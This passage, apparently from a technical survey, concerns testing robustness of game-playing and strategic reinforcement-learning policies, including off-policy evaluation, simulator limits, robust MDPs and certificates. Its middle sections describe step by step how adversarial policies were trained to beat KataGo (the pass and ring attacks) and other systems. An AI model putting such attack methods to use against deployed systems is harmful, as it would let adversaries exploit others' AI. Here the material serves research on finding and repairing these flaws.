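| Combine the weights with a learned prediction of the return | The weights only have to correct the prediction's errors | The prediction must be good in situations that the old policy seldom reached |
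| Compare how often each policy reaches a situation, instead of multiplying along the episode | The variance need no longer grow exponentially with length | The recorded situation must contain everything that affects what happens next |

The requirement in the last row is hard to meet in a strategic setting, because what happens next may depend on an opponent's hidden cards or memory of earlier encounters.

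A more basic problem is that the factors for the other parties cancel only if those parties would have replied to the new policy as they did to the old one. A rival trader who notices that a bank now chooses A nine times in ten may change her replies, and none of these methods corrects for that, because the old records contain no examples of her new replies. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for short interactions in which the old policy deliberately varied its choices and the other side is unlikely to notice the change. An online shop that showed randomly chosen offers to individual customers would be a good example.

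### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator lets testers run the new policy itself as many times as their computers allow. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests possible. They added that the main doubts in such tests concern the testing method, such as whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy.

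For a learned strategy, the doubts include the simulator's physics and its opponents, since it contains only what its builders thought to put in. Let q be the share of real encounters that involve something the simulator lacks, such as an unfamiliar jamming technique. The real failure rate is then

(1 − q) × (failure rate in encounters the simulator covers) + q × (failure rate in the rest)

A million runs without a failure show that the failure rate in the encounters a simulator covers is below about 3 in a million, provided the simulator represents them correctly, but they give no evidence about other encounters. A cautious tester can assume that the system always fails in those. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that engineers could make the same assumption about cases where a design assumption breaks down. If the simulator doesn't cover 1% of encounters, the bound on the total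 failure rate is about 1.0003%. Ten times as many runs would lower it only to about 1.00003%, so the tester would do better to spend her time finding out what the simulator lacks.

Simulations can still reveal weaknesses. In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) used learned agents to look for weak points in military plans. The team, from Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces, used ReLeGSim, a simulator of battalion-level combat with terrain built from real elevation data and satellite images. A planner draws attack routes on a map, places units and sets objectives. Learned agents then carry out the plan against an opposing side that strictly follows its own orders.

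The agents first learned to fight without a plan, and the routes they preferred gave Möbius and colleagues ideas for plans. To make the agents follow a plan, the team at first rewarded them for staying near their assigned route. This worked badly, and the code for the reward grew to more than 200 lines. The team then had the software block every action that departed from the plan. Training took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors. The scenarios grew to seven units a side, and every unit had a plan except, in some cases, one reserve. The planner runs the plan many times from varied starting conditions, records how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how many units are lost, and examines maps of where the units moved and fought.

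If a flanking attack fails in nearly every run, the planner has good reason to recheck that flank, and she can check the distances and terrain without trusting the simulator. But the simulation may also cause the failures. An agent that cannot leave its route cannot avoid an ambush as a real company might, and Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that blocking actions can rule out useful deviations from a plan. They report no comparison with field exercises or real operations and leave open how well the agents would cope with new environments. Their suggestion that planners can use the analysis to ensure that plans are "robust and effective in real-world scenarios" therefore goes beyond their evidence.

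Engineers can narrow the physical part of the simulator gap by correcting the simulator wherever real flights differ from simulated ones. They can also randomly vary simulated conditions, such as sensor errors or aircraft weight, so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting.

The part of the gap that concerns opponents is harder to close. Learned opponents can discover tactics the builders never imagined, but only tactics the simulator's rules allow. The value of q can also change, because an enemy who learns that the simulator had no decoys has a reason to use them in every encounter.

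### How deployment changes the conditions

Even a perfect simulator of present conditions can go out of date once other people start responding to the system. In machine learning, the term "performative prediction" describes cases where deploying a model changes the conditions it was built to predict. A test before deployment measures how well the new policy does in conditions that arose under the old one, rather than in those its users will face after deployment.

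Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $6. Both charge $10, and each sells to 50 of the 100 customers, so each makes $200. One shop tests a new pricing policy on its records, in which the rival always charges $10. The policy recommends $9, which should attract all 100 customers and earn $300. The rival then matches the $9 price, the customers split evenly, and the shop makes $150. If the shop retrains the policy on the new records, it recommends $8 and forecasts $200, but the rival matches that price too and the shop makes $100. Each forecast was correct for the rival's price in the records, but the shop's profit has halved.

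A policy can keep its benefit after others react to it, and repeated retraining can converge if their reactions are mild. Suppose that after each release the best new value of a setting is a + ε × (the current value), where ε measures how strongly others react. If ε is between 0 and 1, the setting approaches a/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.5, its distance from that limit halves with each round of retraining and falls below 1% of the starting distance after seven rounds. If ε is greater than 1, the distance grows. A gradual release can reveal how others react before much depends on the system, though an opponent may hide her reaction until the release is complete.

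Retraining also produces a new policy, and the old policy's record may not reflect the new one's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining can adjust every coefficient in a neural network, whereas a programmer's repair may change only a few lines.

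Suppose a company retrains its network-defence system every week and observes 1,000 independent trials of each version. After a year, it has 52,000 trials without a failure. If these were all trials of one fixed policy, they would show that its failure rate is below about 0.006%. But the current version was used in at most 1,000 of them, which show only that its failure rate is below 0.3%.

The company could argue that its training method has produced a good policy every time. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for arguments of this kind. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

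(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five good training runs out of five, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the next run will also be good. A cautious estimate is justified for deep reinforcement learning, because changing only the random seed can drastically alter the outcome.

Developers who train with many seeds and keep the policy with the best test result can also overestimate how good that policy is. If 20 policies would each win 90% of their games in the long run, and each plays 100 test games, the best of them will probably win about 95 by luck. The developers can correct for this by testing the chosen policy again on new games.

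A company can preserve the value of its record by freezing the policy or changing it only slightly. If the old and new policies would choose the same action at least 99.9% of the time in every situation, and nobody else reacts to the change, the failure rate over a 50-step episode can rise by at most 50 × 0.1% = 5 percentage points. That bound may be acceptable for a system that recommends discounts, but it is far too loose for one that must fail less than once in 10,000 episodes.

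### What testing can establish

Showing that a system is unfit takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 behavioural competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Testing can reveal a crash rate that high quickly, because a human driver would have only about a 0.3% chance of crashing at all in 1,000 miles. The tests also found a number of previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which the developers can now work on.

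Testing can also show which of two versions is better under stated conditions. If a new version wins 55% of its games against the old one, about 600 games give a good chance of showing that the advantage isn't due to luck, though the result holds only for that pairing.

Testers can also support a claim about safety if it is modest and specific enough. After 299 trials without a failure, they can say that this version, against opponents of this kind and in these conditions, probably fails less than once in 100 trials. Andrulis and colleagues are right that testers often cannot establish more than this when the stakes are high and opponents adapt, but that does not make robustness untestable in general. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The two had proposed no such limit, because it depends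 on the system, the evidence testers can collect about it and the confidence its users need.

Users can also decide to require less reliability from the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A station that needs a lower risk has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

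## Experiments that train opponents to beat a system

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular system using only legal moves. Testers can use one to find flaws that ordinary play seldom reveals. The most thorough experiments of this kind tested KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019. Many enthusiasts and professionals have since used it as a playing partner and analysis tool, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its flaws before their trained opponents did.

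### How the attacker learns

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

1. Freeze the victim. KataGo learns nothing during the attack.
2. Train the attacker only on its own moves. It starts with random coefficients and plays against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The software discards the data from KataGo's turns, because the attacker should learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
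3. Query the victim during search. When the attacker's tree search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it draws the move from KataGo's policy network. This ignores KataGo's own search. Simulating that search in full would be more accurate, but would multiply the cost by the number of positions KataGo examines.
4. Raise the victim's strength in stages. A beginner that lost every game would learn very little, so the attacker first meets an early version of KataGo that doesn't search. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

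The usual measure of how much a program searches is the number of visits, or passes through the search tree, it makes before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and under the scoring rules KataGo was trained to use, that territory then earned no points. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker then passed and won. Training this attacker took 20.4 GPU days (a GPU day is one day's work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the GPU time used to train KataGo.

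Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a more serious flaw.

### The ring attack

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. Even an amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring.

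At 4,096 visits per move, the patched KataGo lost 1,007 of 1,052 games to this attack, or 95.7%. More search reduced the losses, but the attacker still won 72% of its games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU days, which Wang and colleagues put at about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

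Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Other researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players get stronger. If that were always true, a program's record against strong opponents would be a fair guide to its results against weak ones, but KataGo's record did not predict its losses to this attacker.

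For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over could avoid the loss. However, a supervisor who relied on KataGo's displayed chance of winning would usually notice the problem too late to step in.

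Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on a ring position with its activity on a nearly identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few parts of the 26th. This suggests where the flaw lies, but they knew which two positions to compare only because the attacker had already won with the ring.

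The attack also works on other programs, although the trained attacker does not transfer well. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team did much better by studying the attacker's games and copying the idea. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would virtually never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the ring attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

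### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack sets a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits averages 0.914 per game. Two perfect players who alternate colours would average 0, so the patched KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.91, out of a possible 1. A low score is much weaker evidence that a system is hard to exploit, because a stronger attack may exist.

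The approximate best response method of Timbers and colleagues shows how much the result of such a test can depend on the attacker. The method resembles the attack on KataGo, but it also handles hidden cards by using the victim's bets to estimate which cards it is likely to hold. In games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the attacker recovered between 95% and 99.9% of the true exploitability of policies that roughly approximated an equilibrium.

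They could not check the attacker this way in larger games. In Go, their attacker won about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another, with both versions making 800 search passes per move. When they increased the victim's search in stages during training, the win rate rose to around 90% by their account. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 passes. On either reading, a tester who stopped after the first attempt would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the system was.

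In poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that won 1.26 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Earlier researchers had tuned a much simpler attacker by hand. It only checked or called in the first two betting rounds, and it won 4.02 big blinds per hand against the original Slumbot. Both losses are larger than the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player would lose by folding every hand.

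A tester who chooses between two policies by playing them against each other can pick the more exploitable one. One of the two AlphaZero versions lost about 77% of its games against the other, but the attacker beat this weaker version only half as often as it beat the stronger one.

A failed attack is more informative if the tester reports how much effort went into it. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. For a win rate of 50%, this minimum can't exceed the computation used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. A successful attack is therefore notable when it uses far less. After a failed attack, a tester could report, for example, that "no attacker trained with a tenth of the system's own computation won more than 5% of its games." Others can check this claim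 and try to refute it, though it covers only the attack methods that the testers tried.

These experiments qualify the claim by Andrulis and colleagues that testers often cannot validate robustness in complex settings. Testers showed that KataGo was not robust, and they did it with a fraction of the compute used to train it and no explanation of its moves.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Players can quickly learn to counter the ring attack, so it seemed likely that a superhuman program could too. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The last column of the table gives the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it built on, as a share of the computation used to train the victim.

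| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
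| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round ring attack | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row has 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computation.

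In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions in which a ring attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

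The "gift" attack exploits a different flaw. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues were still able to train another ring attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

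For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games in each round were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the ninth-round attacker won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits. They also trained another attacker from an early checkpoint that did not yet use the ring attack. It found its own version of the attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

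The rings in these games look much alike to a human, and the same counter works against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what they have in common. The training may also have weakened its ordinary play, since the original, undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the nine-round version when both made 4,096 visits.

The third defence used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top human players, and it won two of three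 games against professionals. A retrained ring attacker then beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

Training this attacker took almost five times as much computation as training the transformer, but most of that went into the original attack. The retraining took less computation than training the transformer. The result makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that judge positions the way it does. They have not ruled out a deeper problem with neural networks, or that a much larger transformer would do better.

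With few resources, each defence could stop a particular attack, and most made new attacks harder. The new attacker that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. An opponent with limited resources might give up, but the ninth-round attacker shows that a more determined one would not have to.

### A more favourable result for another design

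Another team has reported better results from a network that combines the two designs by alternating convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, described in *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and a revised version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The team started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and played each 30 times against the original ring attacker. The attacker won 70.44% of the 720 games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network also played better in general, winning 60.9% of its games against four versions of KataGo, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

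The test was demanding in one respect, because the network had to escape from a ring it had no chance to avoid. But the attacker had learned to beat KataGo, and Wu and colleagues report no attempt to retrain it against their new network. Retraining can make a large difference. Against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, the original attacker won only 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, while the retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. Wu and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their network would resist other kinds of attack.

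Results also varied widely between positions, which the average does not show. The mixed network lost none of its 30 games from one position and half its games from another, and an opponent who could choose would steer towards the second. Both networks were fairly small and had learned from a million human games instead of self-play. Wu and colleagues expect self-play to reduce the losses further, but if it causes the flaw, as Tseng and colleagues suspect, it could increase the losses instead.

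### Training against varied conditions and opponents

The defences of KataGo all started from a known attack. Designers can also try to make a policy robust before anyone attacks it, by varying what it encounters in training.

Domain randomisation is the random variation of simulated conditions, such as wind or aircraft weight, within ranges the designers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return:

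J(π) = average over conditions c of [expected return of π under c]

This keeps the policy from depending on one exact setting, but it still rewards a good average. Suppose there are ten equally likely weather conditions. Policy A wins 95% of its fights in every condition. Policy B wins 99% in nine of them and 60% in the tenth, for an average of 95.1%. Training on the average selects B, although an enemy who waits for the tenth condition will beat B 40% of the time, compared with 5% for A. Designers can train for the worst condition instead of the average, but only within the ranges they thought to include.

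In league or population training, designers keep a collection of policies, often including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others, and train new policies against a mixture of them. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

One systematic version is the double-oracle method. In rock-paper-scissors, both players start with a collection of strategies that contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", so each player adds it. In a game limited to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. Once both players add scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mixture, so the method stops.

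Go has too many strategies to list, and adding each new one to the collection requires a long training run that may fail to find the best response. Wang and colleagues expect population methods to be more robust than self-play but to require more computation. The nine-round defence suggests that the number of opponents matters less than how different they are. Its attackers took 18 times as much computation to train as its defenders, yet they all used some form of ring. KataGo would probably have learned nothing about the gift attack from a league of such attackers.

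*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods that aim for more variety. MAESTRO chooses the training environment and the opponent together, because an opponent that is harmless on one map may be dangerous on another. MADRID searches for starting situations in which a finished policy fails. It uses a quality-diversity search, which keeps many different solutions instead of only the best one. It is faster than the attacks on KataGo because it doesn't have to train an attacker, and the different failures it finds are more useful for repairs than many variants of one failure would be. Someone still has to show that an opponent can bring about one of these situations before it counts as an attack.

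### Network defence and third parties

Network defence suits these methods well because defenders expect intruders to adapt. Suppose a company has tested two learned defenders, each against the same two learned intruders, in a simulated network. The table gives the average damage per intrusion on an arbitrary scale.

| | Intruder 1 targets servers | Intruder 2 targets laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A mostly watches servers | 1 | 9 |
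| Defender B mostly watches laptops | 6 | 2 |

Defender B has the better average, 4 against 5, but an intruder who knows that the company uses B will target servers and do 6 points of damage. If the company instead picks A a third of the time and B two-thirds, at random, both intruders do 4.33 points on average:

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 6 = ⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 2 ≈ 4.33

This is the best the company can do with these two defenders against these two intruders. Under the double-oracle method, testers next train a third intruder against the mixture. Suppose it gets in through the printers and does 7 points of damage. The mixture is then at least 2.67 points worse than it seemed, and the testers train a new defender against all three intruders. They stop when neither side gains much from a new policy.

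*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025) applies the double-oracle method to learned defenders in simulated networks. This is a better basis for trust than a score against a fixed list of scripted intrusions, because the intruders respond to the defender. But if the simulator contains no printers, the method will stop with a mixture of defenders that looks safe but that a real intruder can get past through a printer.

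In the two-player setting, the defender is also assumed to know who the opponent is. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns attacks in systems with many parties, where the attacker works through an agent that appears to be on neither side. Suppose a shop's policy has learned to match the lowest price on a marketplace, and the shop sells 50 units a day at $10. Another seller lists its only unit at $7. The shop matches that price and loses $150 in revenue that day on the same 50 sales. The other seller need not lose anything, and a customer who wanted to buy in bulk would have good reason to arrange the listing.

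Such attacks are difficult to test for because exploitability, as defined for two-player zero-sum games, does not cover them. An equilibrium policy also does not guarantee a minimum result when there are more than two parties, because two can act together against a third. Testers have to decide which bystanders could influence the system and train attackers in those roles too.

### How far the lesson carries beyond Go

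Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest settings in which to build a robust system. Programs already play far better than humans, an attacker can choose only among legal moves, and the game is zero-sum, so robustness need not conflict with playing well. If defences fail in Go, they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in messier settings. Wang and colleagues, however, allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But earlier experiments also found adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots, and Slumbot lost heavily to attackers in poker.

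Go also favours the attacker in some ways. A stone stays where a player puts it, and chance can't disrupt an attacker who takes a hundred moves to build a ring. A pilot who tried to lead an enemy's policy into an equally precise trap would have to cope with wind, radar errors and missiles that miss. This noise would defeat some attacks but not others, and it could also push the policy into situations it handles badly without the pilot doing anything.

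The largest difference between these experiments and real-world use is probably the attacker's access to the victim. The attackers of KataGo could query its network and play as many games against it as their computing power allowed. An air force does not let its enemies practise against its software, though an enemy might capture an aircraft or steal the code. Anyone can buy a commercial pricing program. Timbers and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't query a policy directly can train a second network to imitate its observed behaviour and practise against that, although the attack will be weaker. The experience with FineArt suggests that an attacker could also find a flaw in an open system and try it on a closed one built in a similar way. Secrecy therefore protects a system less if its designers used a standard training method.

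The experiments also kept the victim's policy fixed while the attacker trained against it. A real owner can change the policy after the first few losses, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that defences which update while an attacker is still learning may work better than the three they tested. Such a defence works only if the early losses are small enough to survive and easy to notice, which is more likely in pricing than in air combat or network defence.

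## Proofs and enforced limits on behaviour

Even if one attack on a learned policy fails, another may succeed. A mathematical proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases no tester has thought of. But every proof about a learned policy assumes something about the other parties, and an opponent can act outside those assumptions.

### Planning for the worst environment

Ordinary training treats the world's responses as fixed probabilities, so that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation with a certain chance. In a robust decision process, designers replace this single set of probabilities with a collection of them, called the uncertainty set, and look for the policy whose worst result is best:

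max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

Here P is a complete description of how the world responds, 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, and R(π, P) is the expected discounted return of policy π when the world responds according to P. Designers might build 𝒫 by estimating each probability from records and allowing a margin of error around it. If they solve the problem exactly and the real world lies in 𝒫, the policy's average return will be at least the calculated worst case. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describe the problem as a game against an adversary who picks P once, before play begins.

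Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be intractable. Suppose the system earns a reward at only one location, and an adversary controls the routes between locations. To keep the system away from the reward for as long as possible, the adversary must find a tour that visits every other location once before returning. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding such tours. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without restrictions on the uncertainty set 𝒫, even approximating the worst case is as hard as finding such a tour.

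The calculation becomes manageable if the adversary chooses her worst response separately for each situation and action, a condition called sa-rectangularity. Designers can then solve for one situation at a time:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of the expected value of r + γV(s′) ]

where V(s) is the guaranteed return from situation s, 𝒫(s,a) is the set of possible responses to action a, and s′ is the next situation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also describes a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses separately for each situation but not for each action.

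The difference matters a great deal in rock-paper-scissors. If the adversary can choose separately for each action, she always answers with the winning sign. The guaranteed result is then −1 for every policy, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Under the weaker condition, she has to commit before seeing the player's sign, so the player can guarantee 0 by choosing each sign a third of the time.

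The weaker condition can still make the adversary stronger than any real opponent. An enemy with two missiles can fire only two in total, but an adversary that chooses separately in every situation can fire two in each. A policy trained against this adversary may avoid fights it would have won. Designers can prevent this by recording the number of missiles left as part of the situation, but each addition multiplies the number of situations. They can also use an uncertainty set in which the adversary's choices are linked. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reviews methods for such sets, including some that find the exact worst case but require significant computation.

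Linked choices also let a policy learn about its opponent during play. Suppose an enemy has one ambush team and keeps it on either the north road or the south road for ten days. A convoy that tosses a coin every morning gets through 5 times on average. A convoy that tosses a coin only on the first morning, and then uses the road it knows to be clear, gets through 9.5 times on average. Grand-Clément uses an example with the same structure to show that the best robust policy may need memory. The proof of 9.5 is correct, but it assumes that the opponent doesn't adapt. If the enemy can move the team every night, she will put it wherever the second convoy is about to go, and that convoy will get through only 0.5 times on average.

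Users can also find it hard to understand why a robust policy acts cautiously. *RAISE* (2026), from the University of Tsukuba, trains a policy to withstand noise in its actions and explains its caution. During training, an adversary controls 10% of every action. If the policy steers fully left (−1) and the adversary fully right (+1), the vehicle's steering is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. The system learns a separate value estimate for each component of the reward, such as avoiding a cliff or reaching a goal. When a user asks why it chose one action instead of another, the software compares the two under the same worst disturbance and lists the components that favour the chosen action.

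The Tsukuba team doubled the weight of a simulated hopping robot, and an ordinary policy fell over. According to the explanations, the robust policy chose differently mainly to stay upright. On a simple map with cliffs, leaving the adversary out of the comparison changed the explanation in three of the five situations examined. In another test on that map, the method gave no explanation in 35% to 45% of situations because its estimates were higher for the ordinary policy's action, though most were near-ties.

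The team proved that the separate estimates add up to the correct robust value when a table can hold every situation, but the neural-network version has no such guarantee. That version was about as robust as an existing method across 121 combinations of weight and friction. However, the team chose each policy by its results on such combinations, so every method's scores are probably too high. An adversary that changes each action by 10% is also more like wind or a worn motor than an opponent who plans.

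### Certificates for perturbed observations

Other proofs, called certificates, guarantee that a policy's action or return cannot change much if someone alters its observations by less than a stated amount. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) want to use such guarantees to end the cycle in which attackers defeat each new defence.

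Many certificates depend on smoothing, in which designers add random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. A small deliberate change is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can't alter the policy's average behaviour by much. Suppose that returns are never negative and that a policy earns at least 100 points in 99% of episodes when the noise has standard deviation σ. A theorem in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) implies that if the changes to the observations have total size τ, then

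expected return ≥ 100 × Φ(2.33 − τ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ(2.33) is 0.99. The expected return stays above 90 for changes up to about σ and above 50 for changes up to about 2.3σ. More noise allows larger changes but makes it harder for the policy to earn 100 points in the first place.

*CROP* (2021) certifies individual actions as well as returns. The larger the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, the more an attacker must alter the observation to make the policy switch actions.

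Li and colleagues extend return certificates to users who dislike variable results. In two simulated control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, they found that training policies to be somewhat risk-averse usually raised the guaranteed result. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly conservative and lowered it again. Their proof assumes that the whole disturbance falls on the first observation. They estimate the guarantee from sampled episodes, at 99% confidence, so it holds in real use only if the simulator is accurate.

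These certificates do not cover an opponent's unusual but legal plan. They assume that the attacker changes the system's input without changing the real situation, and that the other parties respond to each action with the same probabilities as before. In the ring attack, KataGo's input showed every stone correctly, but the attacker had changed the position itself. That position was also not close to an ordinary one in the sense the proofs require. If the network's input for each point on the board is either 0 or 1, any different position changes at least one input by 1. A certificate for changes smaller than 1 would therefore cover no other legal position.

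Certificates are more useful against faulty sensors, mild radar jamming or slightly falsified price data. But *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attackers: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. A certificate for observations does not cover attacks on the other four.

### Verifying a network

Formal verification proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a range. For a collision-avoidance network, the property might be that it never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. The range contains far too many inputs to test individually, so verifiers calculate with whole ranges of inputs.

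Li and colleagues describe one such method, CARRL, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer and then selects the action with the best guaranteed value. The ranges it calculates can be much too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and a network's output is the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x). Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so simple range arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2. The output is always 1, but the arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same x.

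Splitting the range of x into ten pieces narrows the calculated output to between 0.9 and 1.1. With five inputs, splitting each range into ten gives 100,000 combinations, which a computer can check. A Go board with one input for each of its 361 points would give 10³⁶¹ combinations, too many to check.

Exact methods work out which units are on and which are off. A network with 300 simple threshold units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns, though a good solver can rule out most of them in large groups. Researchers have proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks of about this size, with five inputs each. For much larger networks, they usually prove only that the output keeps some property under small perturbations of one input.

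Strategic failures usually develop over many decisions, but each of these proofs covers only one. To verify a whole encounter, engineers also need a model of what the opponent may do, and they must be able to state the property they want to prove. After the ring attack, a tester could ask for proof that KataGo always saves a large ring when it can, but nobody knew to ask for this beforehand. Even a proof about the network would not establish which move KataGo plays, because its tree search can choose a different move from the one the network ranks first.

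### What self-play guarantees

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game earns at least the value of the game against every legal opponent, so this guarantee does not depend on a list of environments or a limit on perturbations. Idealised self-play approaches such a policy.

Suppose two players meet over many rounds and adjust their policies as they go. A player's regret is how much higher her average payoff would have been if she had used the best single policy in every round, with her opponent's play unchanged. Some learning rules guarantee that regret shrinks towards zero however the opponent plays. Let both players' regrets be at most ε, let ū be the first player's average payoff, and let x̄ and ȳ be the mixtures of policies that the first and second players used over all the rounds.

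The first player's low regret means that no policy earns more than ū + ε against ȳ. The second player's payoff is the negative of the first player's, so her low regret means that no policy can hold x̄ below ū − ε. Therefore

[max over x of u(x, ȳ)] − [min over y of u(x̄, y)] ≤ 2ε

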